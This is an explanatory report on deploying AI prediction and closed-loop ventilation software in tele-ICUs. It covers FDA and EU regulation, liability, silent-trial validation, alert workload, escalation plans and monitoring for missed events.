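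A network failure can disable the central display while the bedside equipment keeps working. Ransomware shut down computers at Springhill Medical Center in Mobile, Alabama, in July 2019. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 on a lawsuit by Teiranni Kidd, who gave birth there during the attack. The large screen that showed babies' heart rates at the nurses' station wasn't working, so fewer people could see the trace from Kidd's room. Kidd's daughter was born with the umbilical cord around her neck and severe brain damage, and died nine months later. The obstetrician wrote to a colleague that she would have delivered the baby by caesarean if she had seen the trace. The hospital denied wrongdoing.

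This case occurred on a labour ward, and the outage is alleged to have caused the death. But a tele-ICU depends on the network even more than a nurses' station does. If the link fails, a nurse at the station can walk to the patients, while hub staff lose sight of every patient at once and have to telephone each unit. The bedside team then needs enough people to manage without the hub.

### How safeguards fail together

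Single cases are useful for showing how several protections can fail on the same night. According to Hylton's family, the nurse did not repeat the withdrawal scores, the hospitalist did not examine him, the hub doctor did not ask for an examination, and the hospital did not have anyone ready to intubate.

Staff shortages can weaken all four protections at once, yet planners often treat them as independent. If each fails on one night in ten and the failures are unrelated, all four fail together on one night in 10,000. If each instead fails half the time on the busiest tenth of nights, and less often on the others so that its overall rate is still one night in ten, all four fail together on about one night in 160. A manager who checked them one at a time would notice no difference. The V60 has the same problem in hardware because the treatment and its alarm share a power supply.

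A single case can't show how often any of this happens. Intubation also goes wrong in ICUs with an intensivist on site, and newspapers may never report the resulting deaths. To compare the two arrangements, researchers would need to know how many emergency intubations took place at night under each, and how many of those were late.

The FDA warns against calculating rates from its database of adverse events. Reports may double because a device has become more dangerous, because twice as many hospitals use it, or because a recall was in the news. Manufacturers and hospitals are legally required to report some events, but someone has to recognise the event first. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department estimated that hospitals' incident systems captured only 14% of the harm that Medicare patients suffered in hospital, mostly because staff did not consider the rest reportable.

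### Why a harmful prediction may go unreported

Harm from prediction software is probably even less visible. Suppose a hub's risk list places a patient near the bottom at 2 a.m., the nurse opens other charts, and the patient's circulation fails at 5 a.m. CLEWICU met the minimum sensitivity required for its clearance even though it missed more than a third of events in one test, so a miss like this is expected and doesn't mean the software malfunctioned. If the patient dies, the death certificate will give the illness as the cause, and a reviewer is unlikely to ask about a chart that nobody opened.

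If the software raises an alert and the nurse dismisses it, reviewers will probably blame the nurse. If most of the software's alerts are false, as CLEWICU's were, that largely explains the dismissal. But reviewers investigating one death may not look at false alerts for other patients or from earlier in the shift.

Bad software advice is even harder to trace when a doctor accepts it. If the software recommends too little ventilator support and the intensivist agrees, the order appears in the chart under the intensivist's name. Another doctor reading the chart may disagree with the setting but has no reason to suspect the software unless the hospital kept a record of the recommendation.

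Even a reviewer who suspects a risk model would struggle to tell from a single case whether it failed, whereas one case is enough to show that a ventilator stopped. A model that gave a dying patient a 5% risk of deterioration may be accurate, since about one in 20 such patients should deteriorate, or it may be giving 5% to patients whose true risk is 20%. Telling these apart requires the stored scores and outcomes of hundreds of patients, including those who came to no harm.

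## What regulators and technical standards require

In American law, software that flags deteriorating patients is usually a medical device, even if all it does is put a message on a screen. Congress exempted some decision support in 2016, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which replaced guidance from 2022, explains how the agency interprets the exemption. Software escapes device regulation only if it meets all four of these criteria:

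- It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or signals or patterns from devices that take measurements from the body.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
- It gives a health professional recommendations to consider, not a specific diagnosis or directive.
- The professional can review the basis for each recommendation, and so does not have to rely mainly on the software.

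FDA's examples of ICU tools that meet the criteria include standard order sets for critical care admission, and software that reads a patient's daily blood chemistry and suggests several options for intravenous fluids. Software that looks for a collapsed lung on an X-ray fails the first criterion, even if a doctor can easily check the result.

The 2026 revision relaxed the third criterion. FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules for software that offers a single option when only one is clinically appropriate, as long as the software meets the other criteria.

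### Alerts that leave no time for review

FDA treats a single blood pressure reading as medical information and a stream of readings as a pattern. It gives the example of software that reads hourly oxygen and heart rate values from the electronic record and alerts staff to deterioration, which it considers a device. Routine vital signs from separate clinical encounters generally do not form a pattern. FDA accepts that there is a continuum between single readings and patterns, so it is unclear whether readings taken every four hours on a ward form a pattern. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* treats the 2026 wording on this point as a clarification, not a real change.

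For a tele-ICU hub, the exact boundary hardly matters, because urgent alerts also fail the fourth criterion. FDA reasons that a clinician who must act quickly probably won't have time to review the basis for a recommendation, and that time pressure worsens automation bias. A sepsis alert is therefore a device even if it uses only information from the patient's record. Faruq and Deoras (2026) explained in a March presentation, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, that FDA had removed time pressure from the third criterion but still considers it under the fourth. Software that estimates someone's long-term risk of heart disease may now avoid review, but software that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours does not.

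Whether software counts as a device doesn't depend on who wrote it or whether it uses machine learning. A simple rule written by nurses is as much a device as a neural network if both warn of sepsis, and a hospital's own deterioration model is not necessarily exempt. The guidance is not binding, and an alert can be a device without FDA having reviewed it.

### CLEWICU's clearance

FDA reviewed CLEWICU, the software that predicts failing circulation. FDA's *Medical Devices; Cardiovascular Devices; Classification of the Adjunctive Predictive Cardiovascular Indicator* (2022) put this type of software in Class II, the middle of three risk classes, under 21 CFR 870.2210. AGORA's *Adjunctive predictive cardiovascular indicator*, an unofficial copy of the regulation, defines the type as prescription software that uses vital signs to predict cardiovascular events, for use alongside other information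 and not to direct treatment independently.

Class II devices of this type must meet "special controls", requirements specific to the device type. In outline, the maker must analyse the software's hazards, validate the algorithm on independent data from representative patients, test whether users misread the output, and explain its limits in the labelling.

According to CLEWICU's label, its predictions are for reference only, and clinicians should not base treatment decisions on them alone. A hub intensivist who sees an alert should therefore check the blood pressure trend, the chart and the patient before ordering a vasopressor. But the FDA regulates devices and their makers, not medical practice, so the label restricts how CLEW may market the software more than how doctors use it.

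CLEW brought CLEWICU to market through a 510(k) notification, in which the maker shows that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. For the clearance of 13 January 2024, that device was CLEWICU's own earlier version. CLEW had to show that the models still met the old performance limits with fewer inputs, and it did so using past records.

That shows that the new version performs acceptably by the standard FDA had accepted before, but not that patients do better when staff use the software, that staff respond well to it, or that it will perform as well at another hospital. It also doesn't show how the software compares with rival products. The clearance permits CLEW to sell the device, but FDA states in the clearance letter that its decision does not mean the device complies with other federal requirements, and it reminds CLEW of the rule against misbranding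 a device by reference to its notification.

The 2020 emergency authorisation required hospitals to train everyone who used CLEWICU, keep records of its use and report adverse events (FDA, 2020). It also barred CLEW from suggesting in promotional material that the product was safe or effective. The 2024 letter is addressed only to the company and lists no comparable conditions for hospitals.

### Updates without a new submission

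A significant change to a cleared device normally needs a new premarket notification to FDA. For CLEWICU, FDA also approved a predetermined change control plan, which lets CLEW make specified updates without one. CLEW may retrain the models for a hospital that records fewer or more types of data, or records the same data less often, and it may add new training data to improve sensitivity. The intended use, the user interface, the eight-hour prediction window and the criteria for raising a notification must stay the same. If CLEW made a major change outside the plan without a new premarket notification, it would be selling an adulterated and misbranded device.

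Each new model must pass a test on data not used in its training. The data must come from at least three geographically diverse sites, with no more than half from any one site. This is stricter than the test used to support the clearance, which included patients from two health systems, both in Massachusetts.

The circulation model must still have a sensitivity of at least 60% and a PPV of at least 10%, but the plan allows the PPV target to change with how common the events are. This is statistically reasonable, though it weakens the protection against false alerts. If a model matched CLEWICU's sensitivity and specificity on the UMass records (63% and 93%) in a unit where only 5 in 1,000 predictions preceded an event, its PPV would be about 4%, or one correct alert in 23. The public summary includes no minimum for the adjusted target.

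Devices built on large language models fit this system badly, because their answers vary and the underlying model may belong to another company. In August 2026 FDA published a discussion paper on them, which is not guidance and does not commit the agency to any action. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), FDA proposes to grade risk by how independently the device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. It is considering tests modelled on how doctors qualify, which would first measure clinical knowledge and behaviour against a benchmark and then confirm performance in realistic conditions.

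### Machines that change the treatment

Ventilators that adjust oxygen or PEEP based on a patient's readings fall under the FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023). This nonbinding guidance recommends what manufacturers should design, test and submit. It relies heavily on IEC 60601-1-10, an international standard for developing closed-loop controllers.

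Makers following the standard specify how the system responds to a change, including how quickly it reaches the target, how far it overshoots and how much it drifts afterwards. They also analyse disturbances, such as a change in the patient's position or another drug that alters the response. If the system detects a fault, it switches to a fallback mode, which might continue treatment at a fixed level while reporting the fault to the user.

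The FDA asks manufacturers to consider how long a user needs to react, whether the user can reach the controls, and how much supervision patients will have. A fallback that is safe with a respiratory therapist in the unit may be dangerous when the expert is at a remote hub and has to phone someone. The guidance doesn't discuss tele-ICUs, but a manufacturer that followed these recommendations would have to test the device with remote experts before promoting it for that use.

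The sensor also needs separate evidence, because an oximeter accurate enough for a nurse to read may not be accurate enough to control the oxygen supply. Since a controller can hide a patient's deterioration by increasing treatment, FDA recommends that the device display the current and past amount of treatment, with alarms where necessary, and alert the user when it nears its safe limits. The device should also log mode changes, its own adjustments and clinicians' interventions, which would help an investigator work out whether a death involved the machine, the staff or both.

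A second standard, IEC 60601-1-8, ranks alarm conditions as high, medium or low priority according to how serious the harm could be and how soon it could happen, and sets requirements for the sounds and lights that signal them. A maker can't avoid these requirements by calling an alarm an "alert". If the message exists to control a risk, FDA recommends testing it as part of the alarm system. Compliance makes staff more likely to recognise an urgent signal, but the standard doesn't limit how many signals a hub nurse may receive in a shift.

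FDA gives makers of controllers that use machine learning little specific advice beyond telling them to describe the model, its training and whether the data represent the intended patients. It encourages them to discuss their plans with the agency first. The maker of a system like VentAI therefore has no agreed standard for showing that a learned policy is safe.

### The pandemic exception for remote control

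FDA's *Enforcement Policy for Ventilators and Accessories and Other Respiratory Devices* (2020) allowed manufacturers to add remote control to cleared ventilators without a new premarket notification during the COVID-19 emergency. It described trained staff changing settings from outside an isolation unit to avoid infection. Those staff were still near the patient, so the policy gives little support for control from a hub in another city. It also recommended cybersecurity controls. It covered software that adjusted oxygen automatically only if FDA had already approved the algorithm or device for a clinical investigation.

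In March 2023, FDA set the policy to expire on 7 November of that year unless revised guidance replaced it sooner. It has almost certainly lapsed, so a maker who wants to add remote control would probably need an ordinary submission. A later FDA policy for non-invasive remote monitors allows some changes without a submission, but it excludes remote control and new alarms, according to Foley & Lardner's *FDA's New Enforcement Policy*.

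### European law

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, as written, is stricter than US rules. Under its Rule 11, software that informs diagnosis or treatment is at least Class IIa, so an independent organisation called a notified body must assess it. The class rises to IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Many ICU alerts could plausibly belong in either of these higher classes. Rule 22 puts closed-loop systems in Class III when their diagnostic function largely determines the treatment, whereas standard ICU ventilators in the United States are Class II.

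The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including AI that is itself a medical device and needs assessment by a notified body. Article 14 requires the maker to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, override the system and stop it.

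Article 26 covers "deployers", the organisations that use the system. A hospital would have to:

- follow the maker's instructions
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative
- monitor the system, and report serious incidents to the maker and the authorities
- keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months.

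"Authority" could be the hardest of these requirements for a tele-ICU to meet. If a hub nurse may dismiss an alert but needs the bedside doctor's agreement before anyone acts on it, the hospital may have to give the nurse more authority or assign the oversight to someone else. It is also unclear who the deployer is when one company runs the hub and another owns the hospital. Both may be deployers, since each uses the system in its own work.

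These duties do not yet apply to AI in medical devices. The Act originally set their start date as 2 August 2027, and the European Commission's "digital omnibus" proposal of November 2025 would delay it to 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by the start date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which most of the high-risk requirements would not apply directly. A hospital choosing software now can use Articles 14 and 26 as a checklist, but should check the current text before treating them as future obligations.

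Systems that only carry out rules written by people do not count as AI under a recital in the EU AI Act. INTELLiVENT-ASV may therefore fall outside the Act even though it changes a patient's ventilation by itself, while the Act covers a learned model that only warns a nurse. The Medical Device Regulation still covers both.

### Who is answerable

Suppose a machine-learning model warns at 2 a.m. that a patient's blood pressure is about to fall. The hub nurse dismisses the alert as another of many false alarms, the bedside nurse is busy with another patient, and no doctor reviews the case until the patient's heart stops at 4 a.m. In the United States, the family could sue several parties, and each would probably blame the others.

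The clinicians would have to show that they acted as reasonably careful professionals would in the same position. For the hub doctor, a court may first ask whether there was any duty to this patient. The answer is fairly clear if the doctor had full authority and had already written orders, but much less clear if the doctor had authority only in emergencies and had never opened the chart. Telemedicine doctors also generally need a licence in the state where the patient is, so a hub that covers several states has to meet several sets of rules.

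The hospital is usually liable for its employees' negligence and can also be liable for its own decisions, such as running an ICU with nobody there at night who can intubate. Hylton's parents, for example, sued the health system and its medical group. Contracts between a hospital and an outside hub can settle who pays, but they don't remove the patient's right to sue either one.

A claim against the maker would have to show that the software was defective or its warnings inadequate. One missed event is weak evidence of a defect. The label's instruction to clinicians not to rely on the predictions alone also helps the maker. Clearance helps less, since in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) the US Supreme Court allowed state-law claims over a device cleared by substantial equivalence. It did so largely because the clearance process had examined equivalence, not safety. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008),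 the Court gave much stronger protection to devices that had passed the full Class III approval process.

American courts have not agreed on when software counts as a "product" for strict liability, under which a claimant need not prove negligence. There is also little case law on whether a doctor who follows a cleared model's wrong advice has a defence, or whether one who overrides correct advice was negligent. At present, the answers to both questions are likely to depend on expert testimony about normal practice, which is changing.

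The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A court may presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. A separate proposal would have made it easier to prove that a careless user or maker of AI caused harm, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. Claims against a hospital or doctor therefore still depend mainly on national law.

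### Requiring a human to watch

Nearly all these rules rely on a person to catch the machine's mistakes, but a legal duty to watch does not make anyone good at it. By FDA's own reasoning, clinicians lack the time to review urgent alerts independently, which is partly why the agency treats these alerts as devices. Yet it clears such a device with a label that depends on clinicians doing that review. FDA's review of accuracy reduces the number of errors that staff have to catch, but they still have little time to catch the rest.

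At the higher of the alert rates calculated earlier for CLEWICU at a 150-bed hub, 47 an hour, a nurse handling the alerts alone would have 77 seconds for each. Even if she were competent, trained and fully authorised, as Article 26 requires, she might not have time to open every chart. More time would not solve everything, since doctors under no time pressure in the London simulation still let some unsafe recommendations through. Article 14 sensibly calls for awareness of automation bias, but training did not fully protect doctors from planted errors.

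A weak duty to oversee can also shift blame without reducing harm. If the nurse in the example above was formally responsible for every alert, the hospital and the manufacturer can both say that she had a safeguard and failed to use it. The number of alerts she received that night may then look like an excuse, even though it resulted from someone else's design decision.

Still, having no such duty would be worse. Naming a responsible person means that somebody has the authority to switch the system off, and the required stop controls and logs are useful even if attention lapses. The better response to the objection is to require evidence that the oversight works. FDA's closed-loop guidance comes closest to this, recommending that makers verify that users can take over when the device enters a fallback mode, and that any clinical study record how users respond to faults. Article 14's requirement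 that people can "effectively" oversee a system might come to mean something similar, but the article sets no threshold for effectiveness, such as how quickly hub staff must notice a patient whom the software has wrongly ranked as low risk.

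## How to validate and oversee a deployment

Without legal thresholds for effective oversight, hospitals have to set their own. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine* (Cecconi, Greco and colleagues, 2025) gives recommendations from 22 experts in intensive care and AI. They recommend that hospitals set up AI committees and that researchers test models prospectively in varied ICUs. The experts worked by discussion, without grading the evidence, and did not specify what result should lead a hospital to stop a deployment.

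Published plans mostly follow the same order. A cardiology review, *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* (2026), starts with stored records, then moves to a silent trial, early clinical use, a randomised trial and surveillance. The table adapts that order for a hospital that receives a finished model, and the stopping rules are suggestions.

| Stage | What to measure | What should stop progress | Who decides |
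|---|---|---|---|
| Test on the hospital's own records | Sensitivity, PPV, alerts per bed per day | A result below a minimum set in advance | Hospital's AI committee |
| Silent trial | The same on live data, plus missing data, delays and downtime | A large unexplained fall, or alerts that mostly come after staff have noticed the problem | AI committee and head of the hub |
| Limited use with a named response team | Response times, dismissed alerts, workload | Urgent alerts go unanswered, or other patients wait longer | Medical and nursing heads of the ICU |
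| Controlled comparison | Time to treatment, deaths, staff time | Harm, or no earlier treatment | AI committee, advised by someone outside the project |
| Continued monitoring | Alert burden, missed events, results by hospital and patient group | A fall below the minimum, or a sudden jump in alerts | A named clinician can suspend the software, and the committee decides whether it returns |

The committee should write down its limits before it sees any results, because people who have spent a year on a model will find reasons to accept a weak one. If a hub serves several hospitals, each hospital's committee needs the power to refuse deployment.

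### Stored records, then a silent trial

At the University of California San Diego, Lam and colleagues built Vent.io, a model that predicts which ICU patients will need a ventilator within 24 hours. Under their plan, a new hospital first supplies at least five months of records, and the model goes live there only if its AUROC reaches 0.85. When they tried this on MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston database, the AUROC was 0.73, so the model failed the test. Retraining on Boston records raised it to 0.873.

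A model can pass that test and still overwhelm a hub with false alerts, so the committee should also cap how many it produces for each correct one. Clinicians in San Diego wanted fewer false alarms, so the team set the threshold to catch only 60% of the patients who would need a ventilator. Even then, about one in six flagged patients needed a ventilator.

In a silent trial, the model runs on live data but the staff who treat the patients don't see its output. This can reveal faults that tests on stored records miss. In *The silent trial* (2022), the AUROC of a model for detecting blocked kidneys in infants fell from 0.90 on old records to 0.50, no better than chance, on new patients. The infants' ages, the side of the blocked kidney and the image format had all changed. After the team dealt with these problems, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91. Such faults can arise in even more ways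 in a tele-ICU, where, for example, one hospital may record 40% oxygen as 40 and another as 0.4.

Vent.io's silent trial lasted one month and covered 276 ICU stays, in which 16 patients went on a ventilator. Vent.io's sensitivity was 63%, but with so few cases the true value could be from about 40% to 80%. A hospital needs about 90 cases to estimate sensitivity to within ten percentage points either way, which would take nearly six months at the San Diego trial's rate.

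*How to validate Machine Learning Models Prior to Deployment* (Tonekaboni, Morgenshtern and colleagues, 2022) describes a planned study, also six months long, in a 42-bed children's ICU in Toronto. Medical trainees who are not caring for the patients during the study go to the bed, scan a code and record their judgement of the child's risk before seeing the model's estimate. Because they have examined the child, they may recognise a correct warning even if treatment later prevents the event. The protocol also logs system failures and delays, and compares results by age and first language.

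A silent trial should also show whether the software detects problems before the staff do. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) recommends comparing the time of the first alert with the time clinicians recognised the problem. If 60 of 100 correct alerts arrive after the nurse has called a doctor, at most 40 can lead to earlier treatment.

Silent trials are now fairly common. *STEP* (2026), a paper on pathology software, cites a review that found 75 of them in 16 countries. But Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), which announced a review of such trials, reports that their methods vary widely and that there are no clear guidelines. A vendor's statement that its product passed a silent trial therefore means little unless the hospital knows how long the trial ran and what it measured.

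### Limited use and a fair comparison

Staff see the alerts for the first time in the third stage. DECIDE-AI is a checklist for reporting early clinical studies of AI decision support. *Use of artificial intelligence in critical care* (Pinsky, Bedoya and colleagues, 2024) compares such studies to phase 1 and 2 drug trials, which look at safety before a larger trial tests the benefit. It also recommends studying how the software affects its users, which few researchers have done.

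A hub could start using the alerts in one ICU, on shifts when a named hub nurse and a named bedside responder are both on duty. A second clinician would review every alert the nurse dismissed. The ICU's medical and nursing heads should look at the results each week and be able to switch the alerts off the same day. They should also check how long patients without alerts wait for attention, since the software may shift delays to them. In April 2026, nearly a year after launching its deterioration model, Duke was still extending it across the health system, according to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation (DIHI).

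Many hospitals then compare results before and after the launch. Amusa, Okunola and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, review a well-known comparison for the sepsis model COMPOSER, also from San Diego. Deaths among sepsis patients fell by 1.9 percentage points, a relative reduction of 17%. The "before" period began in January 2021 and lasted 705 days, which included major waves of COVID-19. The "after" period lasted 145 days and ended in April 2023. The model may well have helped, but the pandemic could account for some of the drop in deaths.

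A staggered launch in random order would be a fairer test. A stepped-wedge trial, which uses this design, found that a digital early-warning system on hospital wards did not change deaths, ICU admissions or length of stay; Amusa and colleagues also cite this trial. A single hub will rarely have enough patients to detect a change in deaths, so time to treatment is a more realistic main measure. If patients don't receive treatment earlier, the hospital should remove the alert or change who responds to it.

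### How many alerts a hub can handle

The Avera logs recorded about 80 alerts per ICU stay. If a stay lasts four days, each patient sets off 20 alerts a day, and a hub with 150 occupied beds receives 3,000 a day, or 125 an hour. If each alert takes one minute, two people doing nothing else can handle 120 an hour and would have 60 waiting at the end of a 12-hour shift.

Both assumptions are optimistic. With an average stay of 2.8 days, as in the American veterans' hospitals, the hub would receive nearly 180 alerts an hour and need three people to handle them. A minute is also only long enough to dismiss an alert. If one alert in 20 leads to ten minutes of work with the camera and telephone, the average time per alert rises to nearly a minute and a half, and even the original 125 alerts an hour need three people. Some hubs have only four people for that many beds.

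To show the downside of reducing the load, suppose that alerts come in runs of three, eight minutes apart, that the runs start at random, and that 12 patients across the hub seriously deteriorate each day.

| Change | Items per hour | People needed | Cost among 12 deteriorations a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 125 | 2.1 | |
| Show each run as one item, at 1.5 minutes each | 42 | 1.0 | None, if further worsening reopens the item |
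| Silence the patient's alerts for 30 minutes after each alert | 37 | 0.6 | 1.5 begin during a silence |
| Silence them for six hours | 16 | 0.3 | 7.5 begin during a silence |
| Raise the threshold | 63 | 1.0 | 1.4 more go unflagged |

Grouping alerts should come first because it discards none of them. The risk is that a nurse closes the group after a mild fall in blood pressure and doesn't see a severe one that follows.

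A refractory period saves more work but silences the software after each alert, for 12% of the time with the 30-minute setting and 62% with the six-hour one. The share of deteriorations that occur during these silent periods is probably higher, because patients are more likely to deteriorate soon after an alert than at a random moment. Lam and colleagues used six hours for Vent.io, which may be reasonable for a forecast covering the next 24 hours but would be dangerous for a blood pressure alert. In either case, the software should alert again if the patient gets clearly worse.

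The last row uses the trade-off found for the Philips stability index, where halving the false alerts reduced sensitivity by 12 percentage points. With this option, some alerts may never arrive, rather than just arriving late, because the patient's score stays below the threshold. A hub that chooses it has to keep checking patients without alerts.

Mount Sinai in New York instead has a team of intensive care doctors visit the 15 step-down patients with the highest risk scores each day, according to its *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives*. This keeps the team's workload predictable, but on a bad day the sixteenth patient, whom the team doesn't visit, may be as sick as the first was the day before.

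*Teleneurocritical Care (TeleNCC) Consensus Statement* (Murray, Demaerschalk and colleagues, 2026) sets standards for remote intensive care of patients with brain and nerve emergencies, but its panel could not agree on how many patients one clinician should cover. With no agreed ratio to follow, a hub should calculate its own from its logs, using its busiest hours rather than its average ones.

### Hub first or bedside first

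If the same 125 alerts an hour went straight to 75 bedside nurses with two patients each, each nurse would get about 1.7 an hour, or 20 in a 12-hour shift. COMPOSER also sent its alerts directly to nurses, but each nurse received 1.65 a month. According to Amusa and colleagues, nurses acknowledged nearly all of them promptly. At two Duke hospitals, a simpler early-warning score produced 175,357 alerts in a year, and nurses ignored 86% of them.

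Sending alerts to the bedside can therefore work when they are rare. In the study by Escobar and colleagues, mortality was 16% lower with Kaiser's ward programme, in which remote nurses screen the alerts first. The relative difference for COMPOSER was almost the same, at 17%. Neither study was randomised and neither tested alerts in an ICU, so they cannot show whether it is better to send alerts straight to the bedside or to have remote nurses screen them first.

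An experienced hub nurse can filter out false alerts and add a reason and a request to the ones she passes on. But screening adds a delay and another chance of error. If the model catches 60% of events and the hub nurse wrongly dismisses one correct alert in ten, the bedside team hears about only 54% of them.

Screening alerts at the hub is better for a noisy model that predicts trouble hours ahead, since a few minutes' delay matters little. An alert about immediate danger should go to the hub and the bedside at the same time. Sending alerts directly to the bedside may also suit a treatment that needs several people. In a small before-and-after study, the time to antibiotics fell from 4.2 hours to 1.6 after a surgical ICU introduced an alert that let nurses call a doctor, a pharmacist and the charge nurse to the bed.

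### From an urgent alert to a hand on the patient

Suppose the software warns at 2:00 a.m. that a patient's blood pressure is falling, and the hospital has no intensivist on site. Here is a plan that might work.

1. **2:00.** The alert goes to a named hub nurse. The software records when it arrives and when she opens it.
2. **2:02.** If she hasn't opened it, the alert goes to a second person at the hub.
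3. **2:04.** Whoever has the alert has checked the chart and camera, and calls the bedside nurse. If nobody answers within a minute, the next calls are to the charge nurse and then the hospital's emergency line.
4. **2:06.** The hub intensivist orders treatment or, without the authority to do so, calls the doctor on site. If the intensivist is busy, a backup takes over.
5. **2:10.** A named responder is at the bed and can start treatment.
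6. **2:20.** The hub nurse checks that treatment has begun and that the blood pressure has responded.

No guideline sets these times. The closest recommendation is from Murray and colleagues, who expect the remote specialist to answer a consultation request within 10 to 15 minutes, or sooner if it is urgent. Fifteen minutes is too long for a patient whose circulation is failing, and two such waits in a row would take half an hour.

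If each of the six steps works 95% of the time, and failures are independent, about one alert in four fails at some step. The first steps are the easiest to protect because software can automatically forward an unopened alert. Software can't fix a later failure such as a bedside nurse being too busy with another patient to answer the telephone.

Rules, as well as people, can cause the fourth step to fail. If the hub has authority only in emergencies, its intensivist and the bedside doctor may disagree about whether falling blood pressure is an emergency. They should settle that when the patient arrives. Murray and colleagues also recommend written "if, then" plans. For example, under an evening plan, if the mean pressure stays below 65 mmHg for ten minutes, the bedside nurse might start a particular vasopressor and call the hub. Because the order is already in place, treatment does not have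 to wait for the fourth step.

The fifth step is to check who is available on site. Murray and colleagues say every hospital must have someone available who can manage an airway, place a central line and respond in person. A hospital where nobody can intubate overnight doesn't meet that minimum, however good its video link is. They also agreed that a remote doctor cannot safely be the main provider for an ICU patient. The on-site responder should also practise the route, given what happened in Milford.

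The bedside doctor may look at the patient and decide that the alert is wrong. That may be right, but the bedside and remote teams should both record their reasons, when they will check again, and what would change the decision. If they still disagree, a third doctor named in advance should decide. In the TELESCOPE 2 trial, remote staff record their advice in structured forms that the local team can open, according to *Evaluation of the clinical impact of different telemedicine practices in intensive care*. Such forms would be much more useful to an investigator if they had a field for the bedside team's answer. The American Association of Critical-Care Nurses also wants each programme to have a formal process for reviewing incidents and an escalation route for nurses with concerns about a patient's care.

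### Extra safeguards for closed-loop ventilation

No tele-ICU guideline appears to set rules for ventilators that change their own settings, so a hospital has to base its own rules on the manufacturer's instructions, the FDA's recommendations and the problems that appeared in trials.

The bedside doctor should set limits for each patient. If the limit for oxygen is 60%, for example, the ventilator could notify the hub at 50%, so that staff can respond before it reaches the limit. Widening a limit is a treatment decision, so somebody should examine the patient first.

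Sensors need an independent check. Drudi, Matta and colleagues point out in *On the Purpose of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine* that pulse oximeters are less accurate in people with darker skin and can miss low oxygen. An automated ventilator relying on a wrong reading could leave a patient short of oxygen for hours. Staff should compare the oximeter reading with a blood sample soon after starting the automated mode and at fixed intervals afterwards. The hospital should also check whether the error differs by skin colour among its own patients.

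When the network fails, the hub's screen should remove old risk scores as well as old readings. Murray and colleagues require technical support at all hours and a written procedure for technical failures, and suggest a second video device where hospitals can afford one.

A closed-loop ventilator can keep working without the link to the tele-ICU hub, but somebody in the building still has to supervise it. If nobody there can, the hospital shouldn't use the automated mode at all, since the link may fail at any time. On every shift, at least one person at the bedside should be able to switch the ventilator to manual control and choose safe settings. The hospital should test this with timed drills, including one in which the hub doesn't answer.

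Automation also gives therapists less practice at adjusting ventilators by hand. At the rates in the small trial of patients with ARDS, a therapist who works only with automated ventilators makes roughly an eighth as many manual adjustments. Drudi and colleagues raise loss of skill as a long-term concern with AI in general. How much it affects ventilator care is unknown, but regular simulator sessions and some shifts with conventional ventilation are an inexpensive precaution.

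### What to watch after launch

Hospitals have little evidence to guide long-term monitoring. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found few direct studies of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire their models.

Lam and colleagues propose measuring Vent.io's AUROC over rolling one-month periods and retraining the model on the previous four months if the AUROC drops below 0.85. The weakness is again the small number of events. With 16 ventilated patients among 276, a rough calculation suggests that a model with a true AUROC of 0.90 would fall below 0.85 by chance in about one month in six. A model that had really declined to 0.80 would still pass in nearly one month in four. A three-month period would give fewer false results but would detect a real decline later.

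Retraining can also do harm. When an alert helps save a patient, it looks like a false alert in the new records, and the model may learn that the patient was never at risk. Before retraining, clinicians should review a sample of the apparent false alerts. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* recommends keeping a comparison group of patients whose alerts stay hidden. This is easier to justify while nobody knows whether the alerts help.

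Tracking alert burden can reveal a problem sooner than tracking outcomes. Amusa and colleagues cite a study in which sepsis alerts rose by 43% during the COVID-19 pandemic and the hospital temporarily switched the model off. Someone on duty at night needs the authority to switch a model off. Cecconi and colleagues want companies to report serious incidents within 15 days, but a hub can't wait that long to suspend faulty software. They also recommend building a reporting tool into the clinical software so that nurses can report problems as they happen.

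A hub's average can hide a hospital where the model performs badly. Suppose the model catches 65% of events in nine hospitals but 30% in a tenth, where staff draw blood less often. If all ten have the same number of events, overall sensitivity is 61.5%, close to the rate at the other nine. The hub should report each hospital's results separately and send them to someone at that hospital who can act on them.

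The same applies to patient groups. Amusa and colleagues found a handful of studies that compared performance by race, sex or income, and those studies found differences in false alerts and in how well predicted risks matched observed ones. A group that makes up a tenth of San Diego's patients would have one or two ventilator events a month, so hospitals may need to pool a year or more of data to tell a real difference from chance.

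An alert log contains only the alerts the software raised, so the hub needs to start from the patients to find missed events. Each month, the hub should list every emergency intubation, new vasopressor, cardiac arrest and unexpected death, and check whether an alert came early enough to help.

Suppose the hub finds 90 such events in three months, 40 of which had no alert. A model with 60% sensitivity should miss about 36, so 40 misses is close to expected, but the causes may be surprising. The score was below the threshold in 25 cases, a laboratory value was missing in eight, a refractory period blocked the alert in five, and the system was down in two. The hub could probably have prevented many of the last 15 misses without changing the model.

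This review still misses patients who deteriorated slowly and recovered without needing intubation. To find them, an experienced nurse could regularly examine a random sample of low-ranked patients without seeing their scores, much as the trainees in Toronto judge a child before seeing the model's estimate.
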